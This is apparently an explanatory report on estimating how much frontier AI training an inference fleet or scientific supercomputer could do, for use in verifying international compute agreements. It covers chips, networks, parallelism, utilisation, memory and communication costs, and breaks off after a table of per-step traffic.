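# Can Inference Clusters and Scientific Supercomputers Train Frontier AI Models?

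## What training, inference and scientific computing ask of a cluster

An AI computing cluster is a group of specialised processors, from a few hundred to more than a hundred thousand, that work together over fast networks. Clusters have three main uses. Training creates an AI model by processing enormous amounts of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Scientific computing simulates physical systems such as the weather or a folding protein. Each use favours a somewhat different machine, but the chips are often the same, and an owner can switch a cluster from one use to another.

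International agreements on AI may come to depend on the difference between training, inference and scientific computing. If states agree to limit the largest training runs, they will probably want to leave inference and science alone, and a state could then declare a cluster as an inference fleet or a science machine. The other parties would want to know how much assurance that declaration gives, so their assessor has to estimate how much frontier training the cluster could do if its owner used it that way. Frontier training here means pretraining a model at the leading edge, the long first stage in which thousands of chips work in step and the model learns to predict text.

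### Chips, pods and networks

An accelerator is a processor specialized for multiplying large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units) from NVIDIA or AMD; Google designs its own, the TPU. Engineers measure computing work in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. That speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. An accelerator performs many more operations per second with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, and AI models work well at the lower precision.

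Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Recent accelerators have roughly 80 to 300 gigabytes (GB) of it. A model has to be held in this memory to run at full speed, so memory capacity matters as much as arithmetic speed when assessing a cluster.

A server with four or eight accelerators is a node. A pod is a group of accelerators in which very fast links connect each one to every other. It can be a single node or, in newer designs, a whole rack of 72 GPUs. In the racks that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes (GB) per second to the rest of its rack and receive data at the same rate, for a total of 1.8 terabytes per second. Its bandwidth to other racks is 18 times lower, at 50 GB (400 gigabits) per second each way.

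The back-end network connects nodes or pods and carries traffic between chips working on the same computation. Owners usually keep it separate from the network that carries user requests, files and management traffic. For example, the AMD cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has two physically separate networks, one used only for communication during training and the other for data sets, saved copies of the model and administration.

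Even on a very good back-end network, communication between GPUs slows with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a network that spans several buildings. The delay between GPUs in different racks of the same data-centre zone is 7 times as long as between GPUs in the same rack. It is 15 times as long across zones and 30 times as long across buildings. Bandwidth also falls, as the GPUs could send 2.8 times as much data as the links between zones can carry.

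### One training step, on one chip and on many

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this step. The software draws a batch of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used about 3.2 million tokens per batch. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts each next token. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. These values are the gradients. The optimizer then updates the parameters, using these gradients and the running averages it keeps of earlier ones. When many chips each process part of the batch, they must combine their gradients before the update. This exchange is called gradient synchronisation, and chips that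 finish early have to wait for the slowest.

One chip cannot train a large model because it is too slow and has too little memory. Avesani and colleagues give a simplified estimate that a model with 1.3 billion parameters would need more than three years on a single GPU to process a trillion tokens. Memory becomes a limit sooner. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB. Training takes four to ten times as much, because the chips must also hold the gradients, the optimizer's running averages and the intermediate results of the forward pass. That comes to 0.8 to 2 TB, the entire memory of 10 to 25 GPUs with 80 GB each. The weights, gradients and running averages together are called the training state.

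Engineers divide the work in four ways.

Data parallelism gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. Avesani and colleagues give the example of a small model with 128 million parameters, trained on eight GPUs with a batch of 524,288 tokens. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens and produces about 256 megabytes (MB) of gradients, which all eight then combine. They do this once per step, and the amount of data grows with the size of the model.

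Under tensor parallelism, the chips split the arithmetic inside each layer. If eight GPUs share the small model this way, they have to merge about 50 MB of partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Over twelve layers and the sixteen portions of the batch, each GPU's traffic comes to almost 39 GB per step, about 150 times as much as under data parallelism. The ratio varies with the model and the batch, but it explains why engineers try to keep tensor parallelism inside a pod.

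Pipeline parallelism cuts the model between layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them, so eight GPUs can take twelve each and pass intermediate results down the line and back. Only neighbouring GPUs exchange data, and the amounts are moderate (in the small model, 50 MB in each direction per portion of the batch). The weakness is idle time, since each GPU must wait for results from the one before it. Engineers reduce the gaps by feeding the batch through in smaller portions.

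Expert parallelism suits models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of many blocks of parameters, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this kind, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) gives an example with 256 experts spread evenly across 64 GPUs. Each token goes to eight experts, which may be on eight different nodes, so every GPU keeps sending tokens to many others. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the load on the network by changing the model so that it sends each token to experts on at most four nodes.

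Large runs combine these methods. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) uses a layout with eight pipeline stages and four GPUs per stage for tensor parallelism. Each copy of the model therefore takes 32 GPUs, and data parallelism adds more copies. The paper measures how long different layouts spend on communication, using a benchmark that performs the real exchanges but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses. On one eight-GPU node, communication took less than about 10% of the time. On supercomputers, several layouts spent 30% or more of their time on communication with only a few nodes, although one variant of data parallelism that overlaps its exchanges with the arithmetic stayed under 10% throughout. The slowdown from a low-bandwidth network therefore depends partly on how well engineers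 choose the layout.

### What inference and simulation need

Inference runs only the forward pass. It has no gradients to combine, so copies of a model serving different users don't need to exchange data and can be in different cities. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring computing power, Shavit (2023) observes that inference requires far less bandwidth between chips than training does.

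That holds between copies, but the demands within one copy can be heavy because a large model does not fit on one chip. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 GB, so its parameters alone need nine 80 GB GPUs. The links between those GPUs also limit how fast users get answers. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical ceiling of 67 tokens per second for each user if the GPUs are linked at 400 gigabits per second, and about 1,200 if they sit in one 72-GPU rack. Nobody had tested the second figure, but faster links clearly allow faster answers. A company that wants to serve large models quickly therefore has a commercial reason to buy big, fast pods, which are equally good for training.

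Many operators also divide the work on a request. Prefill processes the user's whole prompt at once, then decode produces the answer token by token, using a cache of intermediate results from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues run the two phases on separate groups of chips, so the cache has to travel between them. This adds traffic, but modest links can carry it. *NetKV* (2026), which models such a cluster, assumes 25 to 100 gigabits per second within a rack, 10 to 25 within a group of racks and 5 to 12 beyond that.

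*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) points out that supercomputers emphasise double precision (64-bit numbers), while AI inference needs fast low-precision arithmetic and a great deal of memory bandwidth. Scientific simulations need the extra precision because small rounding errors can grow over millions of time steps. Many simulations also divide space into blocks and exchange values at the edges at every time step, so supercomputers had good networks long before they were used to train language models. Their chips are no longer specialised for simulation, and the four European supercomputers in the study by Raffi and colleagues all run on NVIDIA or AMD GPUs that also do 16-bit arithmetic.

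### Typical builds

The table compares the usual forms of the three machines. The training row rests mainly on Zhao and colleagues, *Beam Model Technical Report* and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which covers models with 70 to 900 billion active parameters. For inference, *NetKV* supplies the network figures, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the power grid, supplies the site sizes. The supercomputer row follows Raffi and colleagues, except for the storage entry, which is only the common arrangement.

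| Build | Chips | Pod size | Network per chip, outside the pod | Topology | Storage | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built training cluster | About 2,000 to over 100,000 of one type, on one site | 8 or 72 GPUs | 400 Gbit/s | Fat-tree or rail design, on a separate back-end network | Fast, often on its own network, for text and saved copies of the model | One job holds most of the chips for weeks |
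| Inference fleet | Many sites, typically 10 to 30 MW each | 8 or 72 GPUs | From 5–100 Gbit/s between servers up to the same 400 Gbit/s as for training | Tree of switches that thins with distance; ordinary long-distance links between sites | Model weights and cached conversations; little to save | Software sends each request to a copy with spare capacity |
| Scientific supercomputer | Roughly 12,000 to 24,000 GPUs in large European machines | 4 GPUs | 100–200 Gbit/s | Dragonfly | A file system that all users share | Shared queue of many jobs from many users |

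A fat-tree arranges switches in layers, with enough links at each layer that distant chips can communicate at or near full speed. Rail designs need fewer switches because they follow the regular pattern of training traffic. *SAKURAONE* (2025), which describes a Japanese cluster, defines a pure rail design as a flat, dedicated network for the accelerators that leaves out storage and outside traffic. A Dragonfly network consists of densely wired groups with fewer links between groups. It is cheaper at large scale, but a job spread over many groups competes with other jobs for the links between them.

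The rows describe tendencies, and some real clusters don't fit them. *Beam Model Technical Report* comes from a company that used the same racks and network for training and for its core inference, so an assessor could not have told the two uses apart by inspecting the hardware. Google, by contrast, now sells one TPU for training and another for inference. StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* lists pods of up to 9,600 chips for the training TPU and 1,152 for the inference TPU. Even the inference pod, at that size, has sixteen times as many chips as a 72-GPU rack.

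Even a "smaller" inference site can hold more accelerators than the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train V3. If each accelerator draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, a site of 10 to 30 megawatts holds 5,000 to 15,000.

### Why verification needs an estimate of capacity

Proposals for verifying agreements on AI start from declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations confidentially report which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Other parties then check that the stated uses are accurate, whether they are training, inference or work unrelated to AI, and that the owner has not left out any other large-scale use. The paper defines large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips running over several months. These checks are expensive and intrusive, and they are only worth doing where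 a violation is physically possible.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, spell out that filter for an agreement that caps the size of training runs. The verifying side locates the chips, excludes facilities that could not support a large run, and checks that the rest are not being used for one. It can do this through compute accounting, in which the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain after all verified work for a violation, or by capping the data rate between pods. Both the choice of which facilities to exclude and the limit on unexplained chip-hours depend on an estimate of training capacity. If the estimate is too low, a capable cluster may go unmonitored, while an overestimate can lead to unnecessary inspections of facilities such as weather centres. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000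 chips each might train one model together, so excluding a cluster only because it is small is risky.

### The steps of an assessment

The assessment of a single cluster goes through these steps:

1. Fix a reference training run: how many FLOP it takes, how large the model is and how much time the owner would have.
2. Count the accelerators, take their peak speed at low precision, and estimate utilisation, the share of that peak that becomes useful training arithmetic.
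3. Check that the training state fits into the memory of the chips, with room for intermediate results.
4. Work out how much data each training step must move inside pods and between them, and how much longer the step takes on this network than on a good one.
5. Add the losses from failed chips, slow storage and other users.
6. Combine the losses into one number and compare the cluster with the reference run.

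That number is the penalty factor, which is the chip-hours a run needs on the assessed cluster divided by the chip-hours it needs on a purpose-built training cluster with the same chips. A factor of 1 means the cluster is as good as one designed for training. At a factor of 4, three quarters of its chip-hours are wasted. If the training state does not fit in memory, the run has no finite penalty factor. The numerator should be based on the best layout a competent team could find, since an owner who wanted to train would look for it.

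The penalty factor depends on both the training run and the cluster. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a simulation study, compared two networks for training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on the same GPUs. One network gave each node 400 GB per second and the other gave it 200. Relative to the faster network, the slower one has a penalty factor of 1, meaning no slowdown, at up to 2,048 GPUs. At 4,096 GPUs, the factor is 1.64 even with the best layout.

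To estimate what a cluster could train, the assessor divides its chip-hours by the penalty factor. The pretraining run in *Beam Model Technical Report* used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. If a state declares an inference cluster of 20,000 GPUs of the same type, and the assessor arrives at a penalty factor of 3, the cluster is equivalent to a training cluster of about 6,700 GPUs. Its owner could repeat that run in about 20 days.

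## Estimating usable computing power and memory

### Choosing the reference run

Whether a cluster can train a frontier model depends first on how many FLOP the training requires. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps the largest public database of training-compute estimates. In September 2026, its summary still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An assessor can use that run as the reference.

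The figure is a lower bound. No public estimate of comparable quality seems to exist for a closed frontier model released in 2026. Outside observers have guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP for one such model, but they based this on how many chips the company owns and had no information about the training run. Even the published estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI labels its figure for the Chinese model Doubao-pro "high-precision" because it could work from the number of parameters and the size of the data set. It labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, "speculative". Estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine.

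The assessor should therefore repeat the calculation for two larger runs, of 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, training runs would reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2026.

As a second check, Astra's training compute can be estimated from its hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as GPUs from NVIDIA's 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, by Fan, Narayanan and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), reports the best published speed for that class of chip, 1.06 PFLOP/s of useful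 training arithmetic per GPU (1 PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second). At that speed, 100,000 GPUs would do about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which puts Astra closer to 10²⁷ than to 5 × 10²⁷. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the length of the run isn't public and PC Gamer reports that a large part of the computing power went into safety and alignment work. PC Gamer also mentions plans for 400,000 GPUs, which at the same speed could finish 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in under five months.

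It's unclear how much of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was pretraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes 2 (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about 4. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that a token uses count. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token, and its pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens. For pretraining on that many tokens to take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a model would have to use about 3.5 trillion parameters per token, compared with the 130 billion used by the largest model that Fan and colleagues tested.

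Grok 4 may be much bigger than these models, or xAI may have used far more text. More likely, a good part of the FLOP went into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 10,500 GPUs over four weeks for that stage, or about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining took.

If the reference run is too large, every cluster looks less dangerous than it is. An agreement that sets its own FLOP limit avoids this problem because the limit replaces the reference run. Without such a limit, the assessor should also consider some smaller runs.

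The last quantity to set is the length of the training run. Frontier runs usually last a few months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. A commercial developer can't take much longer, because frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and its model would be out of date on release. A state that breaks an agreement could train for longer. If the other parties keep to a cap, the frontier moves slowly, and a run of a year or more could still be worthwhile. It therefore makes sense to calculate for both 90 days and a full year.

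### From chips to years

The basic formula is

time = run size ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s performs 10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The reference run takes about 126 million seconds on this cluster, or four years.

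The table repeats the calculation for other clusters. The GB300 rows use the speed that Fan and colleagues measured on that GPU. All rows assume a network as good as that of a purpose-built training cluster.

| Cluster | Useful speed per chip | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 20% utilisation | 198 TFLOP/s | 8 years | 16 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s, 40% utilisation | 396 TFLOP/s | 4 years | 8 years | 40 years |
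| 100,000 H100s, 40% utilisation | 396 TFLOP/s | 146 days | 293 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 GB300s | 1,060 TFLOP/s | 1.5 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| 100,000 GB300s | 1,060 TFLOP/s | 55 days | 109 days | 1.5 years |

The formula also gives the number of accelerators needed to meet a deadline. Finishing the reference run in 90 days takes about 160,000 H100s or 61,000 GB300s. Finishing in a year takes about 40,000 H100s or 15,000 GB300s. A large inference site can hold about 15,000 accelerators, so one site filled with GB300s could come close to completing the reference run in a year, if the network allowed it.

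An outside estimate agrees with these numbers. Transformer quotes a researcher at Epoch AI who thinks a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. The formula gives 146 days for that many H100s running at 40% of peak performance, which is a plausible length for such a run.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s could be a concern even though it would need four years for the reference run. It could match Beam's pretraining, which took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on the utilisation in its report, in two weeks. In 29 days it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act counts a general-purpose model as a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. Whether the cluster matters to the other parties depends on the compute threshold in their agreement.

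### What utilisation to assume

Utilisation is the hardest of the three factors in the denominator for outsiders to establish. Engineers usually call it model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. They calculate it by multiplying the tokens a chip processes per second by the FLOP each token needs, then dividing by the chip's peak speed.

MFU differs from the "GPU utilisation" that an operator sees on a monitoring screen. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that when a chip waits for data from memory, GPU utilisation can stay high while MFU drops. An inspector who sees 95% GPU utilisation knows that the chips are busy, but can't tell how much training they get done.

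Utilisation is also different from scaling efficiency. Fan and colleagues report a scaling efficiency of 98% from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs, which means that each GPU was almost as fast in the larger group as in the smaller one. Each GPU in the larger group still reached only about 42% of its 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

Well-documented runs have achieved roughly 20% to 40% of peak computing power. In 2024 Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still advises engineers to aim for more than 40%. The newer figures are lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% while pretraining ran steadily and 18% with restarts included, against a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. *EngGPT2* (2026), which covers a much smaller model trained on at most 512 GPUs, reports an average of 21% with peaks of 31%. In a later training stage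 on 64 GPUs, the average was only 8% because special data handling added work.

An assessor can check some of these claims with simple arithmetic. By the rule of 6 FLOP, Beam's pretraining needed at least 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its 6,144 GPUs could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed in 21.9 days, which gives a utilisation of 13%. The rule leaves out the arithmetic for attention, which grows with the length of the text sequences, and Beam trained on long sequences. A true utilisation of 18% is therefore quite believable.

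Despite Beam's low percentage, each of its GPUs did about 405 TFLOP/s of useful work (18% of 2,250 TFLOP/s), almost exactly what an H100 does at 40%. A percentage from one generation of chips therefore can't simply be applied to the next. An assessor who applied Meta's 40% to Beam's GPUs would have expected 900 TFLOP/s.

That speed may nevertheless be within reach. The 1,060 TFLOP/s that Fan and colleagues measured is 2.6 times Beam's speed. Their conditions were favourable. They started from a model with random parameters, forced the tokens to spread evenly across the experts, and averaged the speed over steps after a warm-up, with none of the restarts that a long run has. They also used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work. Still, the software is public, so a competent team with the same racks might get fairly close.

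A cautious estimate can reasonably use about 400 TFLOP/s per H100 and 1,000 TFLOP/s per GB300, which are deliberately high for an average team. Halving them gives a useful lower estimate.

### Mistakes in the peak speed

Errors in the peak speed can be larger than those in utilisation. The worst comes from using the wrong ranking. The TOP500, the standard list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks them by a benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. Raffi and colleagues give both numbers for several European machines:

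| Machine | TOP500 benchmark, 64-bit | Peak speed, 16-bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 435 PFLOP/s | 10,644 PFLOP/s | 24 |
| LUMI | 380 PFLOP/s | 4,562 PFLOP/s | 12 |
| Leonardo | 241 PFLOP/s | 4,313 PFLOP/s | 18 |

Using the TOP500 value in the formula would underestimate these machines' computing power by a factor of 12 to 24. No single correction factor would fix this, because the ratio of 16-bit peak to TOP500 performance depends on the chips. Alps is only 14% faster than LUMI in the TOP500 benchmark, but its 16-bit peak is 2.3 times as high.

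Conversely, vendors' peak speeds overestimate usable computing power when they assume sparsity. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can skip part of a matrix multiplication if half of the numbers in one matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, which doubles the theoretical speed. The matrices in ordinary pretraining don't have that pattern, so the relevant speed is the dense one, which is half the advertised value. For the H100, that is 989 TFLOP/s rather than 1,979.

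Even specialists get this wrong. Raffi and colleagues quote 360 PFLOP/s for a GB300 rack without mentioning that it assumes sparsity, while their values for the supercomputers are dense. (Leonardo's 4,313 PFLOP/s divided by its 13,824 GPUs gives 312 TFLOP/s, the dense peak of the A100.) *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the figure for a 72-GPU rack by 72 and then by two to get 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU.

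Chips with two processors in one package can cause another factor-of-two error. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists AMD's MI250 at 360 TFLOP/s for each of its two halves, or 720 in total. But LUMI uses the MI250X, which is faster than the MI250, and figures from Raffi and colleagues work out to only 383 TFLOP/s for the whole package. The 360 is therefore probably the speed of the whole MI250.

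The third mistake is to ignore the number formats that a chip supports. Older GPUs such as the A100 have no fast 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. The H100 has it, and the newest GPUs also have fast 4-bit arithmetic. Each halving of the precision roughly doubles the peak speed, which can speed up training if the model still learns well with the coarser numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit training speed as a percentage of the 16-bit peak and notes that the result can exceed 100%. Its test model has only 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the method would work at frontier scale. Still, an assessor can't treat the 16-bit peak as an upper limit for chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic. Conversely, chips built only for inference can have a high peak in a format that is useless for training.

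Some chips cannot reach their advertised peak speed. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes a program for training models on consumer GPUs, reports that an NVIDIA L40S achieved about 270 of its advertised 362 TFLOP/s when multiplying two large matrices. The DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, reached about 70% of its peak, while two consumer cards slightly exceeded their specifications, at 103% and 108%. This kind of test would suit an inspection because it needs no access to the owner's models or data, and one multiplication of that size takes about 30 milliseconds on an L40S.

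### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A cluster needs enough memory to hold the model, as well as enough speed. Training and inference require very different amounts of memory. Inference now commonly uses one byte per parameter, plus some memory for cached conversations.

Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, derive the minimum for training with the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers:

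| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weights in 16-bit, for the forward and backward pass | 2 |
| Gradients in 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights in 32-bit | 4 |
| The optimizer's two running averages in 32-bit | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

The master copy is needed because each update changes a weight only slightly, and many of these changes would be lost to rounding in 16-bit numbers. AdamW, the most common optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradients and one of their squares.

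The full training state takes 16 bytes per parameter, 16 times as much as inference at one byte. A 72-GPU rack of the GB200 generation has about 13.5 terabytes (TB) of high-bandwidth memory. A model with 6 trillion parameters takes 6 TB for inference, which leaves more than half of the memory for conversations. The same rack can hold the training state of a model with only about 0.84 trillion parameters. The training state of the 6-trillion-parameter model would need 96 TB, or at least eight racks. A GB300 rack has about 298 GB per GPU, or 21 TB in total, which is enough for the training state of 1.3 trillion parameters.

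The difference in memory needs between training and inference is even clearer on smaller nodes. DeepSeek-V3's training state takes up 10.7 TB and needs 135 GPUs with 80 GB each, while its parameters need nine for inference.

These numbers don't include memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the chips must keep until the backward pass uses them. Their size depends on the batch and the layout. Vooturi and colleagues trained a model with 220 billion parameters on the American supercomputer Aurora. At 16 bytes per parameter, its state takes 3.5 TB, enough to fill 55 of Aurora's 64 GB processors. They used 96 processors for each copy of the model and still had to reduce the memory that intermediate results took up.

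### Making a large model fit

A model whose training state is too big for one pod can still be trained, with some overhead. The most important method is sharding, in which each chip stores only a slice of the state. Sharding the optimizer's share adds the least overhead. When many chips hold copies of the same model, each can store the running averages for a small part of the parameters, update that part and send the result to the others. Vooturi and colleagues used this method for a model with 7 billion parameters, whose full state of 112 GB doesn't fit on a 64 GB processor. Dividing the master copy and the running averages among 3,072 processors leaves each with little more than the 28 GB of 16-bit weights and gradients.

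The weights can be sharded too. Each chip then has to fetch the missing weights from other chips shortly before it needs them and discard them afterwards, in both the forward and the backward pass. Fan and colleagues calculate that this moves 1.5 times as much data as ordinary gradient synchronisation, and the transfers repeat for every portion of the batch rather than once per step.

Good software can keep most of that traffic from slowing training, because the weights each chip needs next are predictable and can be fetched while it is still calculating. If the weights arrive too late, the chip waits, and if they arrive too early, they fill up the memory that sharding was meant to free. With their own timing method, Fan and colleagues trained 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as with an earlier NVIDIA program that shards in a similar way, so a team with the older software could lose up to a third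 of its speed on the same hardware. When the slices sit in different pods, the data has to cross the slower back-end network, and the slowdown depends on that network's bandwidth.

Recomputation saves memory by storing only some of the intermediate results and calculating the rest again during the backward pass. The forward pass is about a third of the arithmetic in a step, so repeating all of it adds at most a third to the work. That extra arithmetic doesn't count as useful, so utilisation falls by up to a quarter, for example from 40% to 30%. Most teams recompute only part of the forward pass, so the loss is smaller.

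Storing the weights at lower precision saves little memory. The software of Fan and colleagues can store them in 8 or 4 bits, but it keeps the gradients in at least 16 bits and, by default, the master copy and the running averages in 32. Those three take up 14 of the 16 bytes per parameter, so shrinking the weights saves less than an eighth of the total. Changing the optimizer saves more. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps only one running average, which reduces the total to about 12 bytes. A GB200 rack could then hold the state of 1.1 trillion parameters. However, Muon has to work on whole tables of weights at once, so when these are sharded, the chips must either exchange more data or repeat each other's calculations.

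The last option is offloading, which moves part of the training state to the server's ordinary memory or even to its disks. ZeRO-Offload and ZeRO-Infinity, both published in 2021, describe methods for doing this. The optimizer's share is the easiest part to move, since the chips need it only once per step. Suppose a GPU with 80 GB handles 10 billion parameters and leaves the master copy and the running averages, 120 GB in total, in the server's memory. In each step it sends out 20 GB of gradients and gets back 20 GB of weights. Over a link of about 64 GB per second, each transfer takes about 0.3 seconds, which is a minor delay in a ten-second step but a serious one in a one-second step. The server's own processor also needs time to calculate the update. Offloading the weights is much slower, because they have to be transferred for every portion of the batch.

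### When memory is the limit

Total memory rarely limits training on a cluster. Ten thousand H100s have 800 TB, enough for the training state of 50 trillion parameters. The largest model that Fan and colleagues tested has 2 trillion parameters and a state of 32 TB, which fits on 400 H100s, but those 400 would take about a hundred years to complete the reference run. A cluster of ordinary accelerators that is fast enough for frontier training therefore almost always has enough memory. The exceptions are clusters of chips with very little memory, which some companies build only for inference.

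Memory does affect the number of chips over which an owner must spread each copy of the model, and therefore the amount of communication. Go and colleagues compared 64 H100s with 32 H200s, which have the same peak speed per chip but 141 GB of memory instead of 80. The H100 cluster had twice the total arithmetic speed and was usually faster. In layouts with heavy communication, though, the H200s were faster if the engineers tuned the configuration carefully.

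An assessor should therefore record both total memory, which shows whether the training state fits at all, and memory per pod, which shows how many pods each copy of the model must span and so how much traffic the back-end network must carry. Each copy of a model with 2 trillion parameters would span at least 50 nodes of eight H100s each, but only two GB300 racks.

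## Estimating the cost of a slower network

The memory check shows how many pods each copy of the model spans. The assessor next works out how much data those pods have to exchange in every training step, and how long that takes on the network in question. The exchange can run in the background while the chips calculate if it is short, but a long one limits the speed of the whole run.

### What the chips exchange

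Gradient synchronisation uses an operation called an all-reduce, which adds up matching tables of numbers from many participants and gives each of them the total. In the crudest version, every copy of the model sends its gradients to every other copy, so with 100 copies each sends 99 times the size of the gradients. Training software usually arranges the participants in a ring instead. It cuts the gradients into as many pieces as there are participants, and each piece travels round the ring once to collect the contributions and a second time to distribute the total. Avesani and colleagues derive the amount that each of p participants sends:

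2 × (p − 1) ÷ p × size of the gradients

With two participants, this equals the size of the gradients, and with 100 it is 1.98 times that size, so the amount per participant hardly grows as the cluster gets larger. Some switches can add up the gradients themselves, which lowers the factor from two to about one.

If a copy of the model fills a pod of 72 GPUs, each GPU holds one seventy-second of the gradients and forms a ring with its counterparts in the other pods. The pod still sends data totaling about twice the size of the gradients. If a pod holds several small copies, its GPUs first add up their gradients over the fast links inside the pod, so the pod sends the same total. When a run uses more than one pod, this traffic has to cross the back-end network.

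Pipeline parallelism sends intermediate results, called activations, between stages. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the hidden size. The size of one transfer is sequences × tokens per sequence × hidden size × bytes per number. In the example in *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025), four sequences of 2,048 tokens, with a hidden size of 8,192 and 16-bit numbers, take up 134 MB. The backward pass returns the same amount. Splitting the batch into smaller portions changes the size and timing of the transfers but not their total. For a pipeline of p stages, the total is 2 × (p − 1) times the data crossing one boundary in one direction, a formula also given in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025).

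Tensor parallelism sends data of the same shape far more often. In the small model of Avesani and colleagues, the eight GPUs combine their 50 MB in an all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. In a ring, each GPU sends 88 MB per all-reduce. A link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) needs about 1.8 milliseconds to send that, which is longer than the arithmetic between two exchanges takes. A 900 GB/s link inside a rack needs 0.1 milliseconds. The ring also takes 14 rounds per all-reduce, each with a start-up delay, and those delays add up when the exchange recurs every millisecond or two. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a pod wherever they can.

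Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026), in *MonkeyTree*, calculated how much traffic one training step of two well-known models causes on 128 GPUs:

| Traffic | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3 175B | Crosses the network between servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB | No |
| Gradient synchronisation | 840 GB | 2.1 TB | Yes |
| Pipeline activations | 48 GB | 72 GB | Yes |

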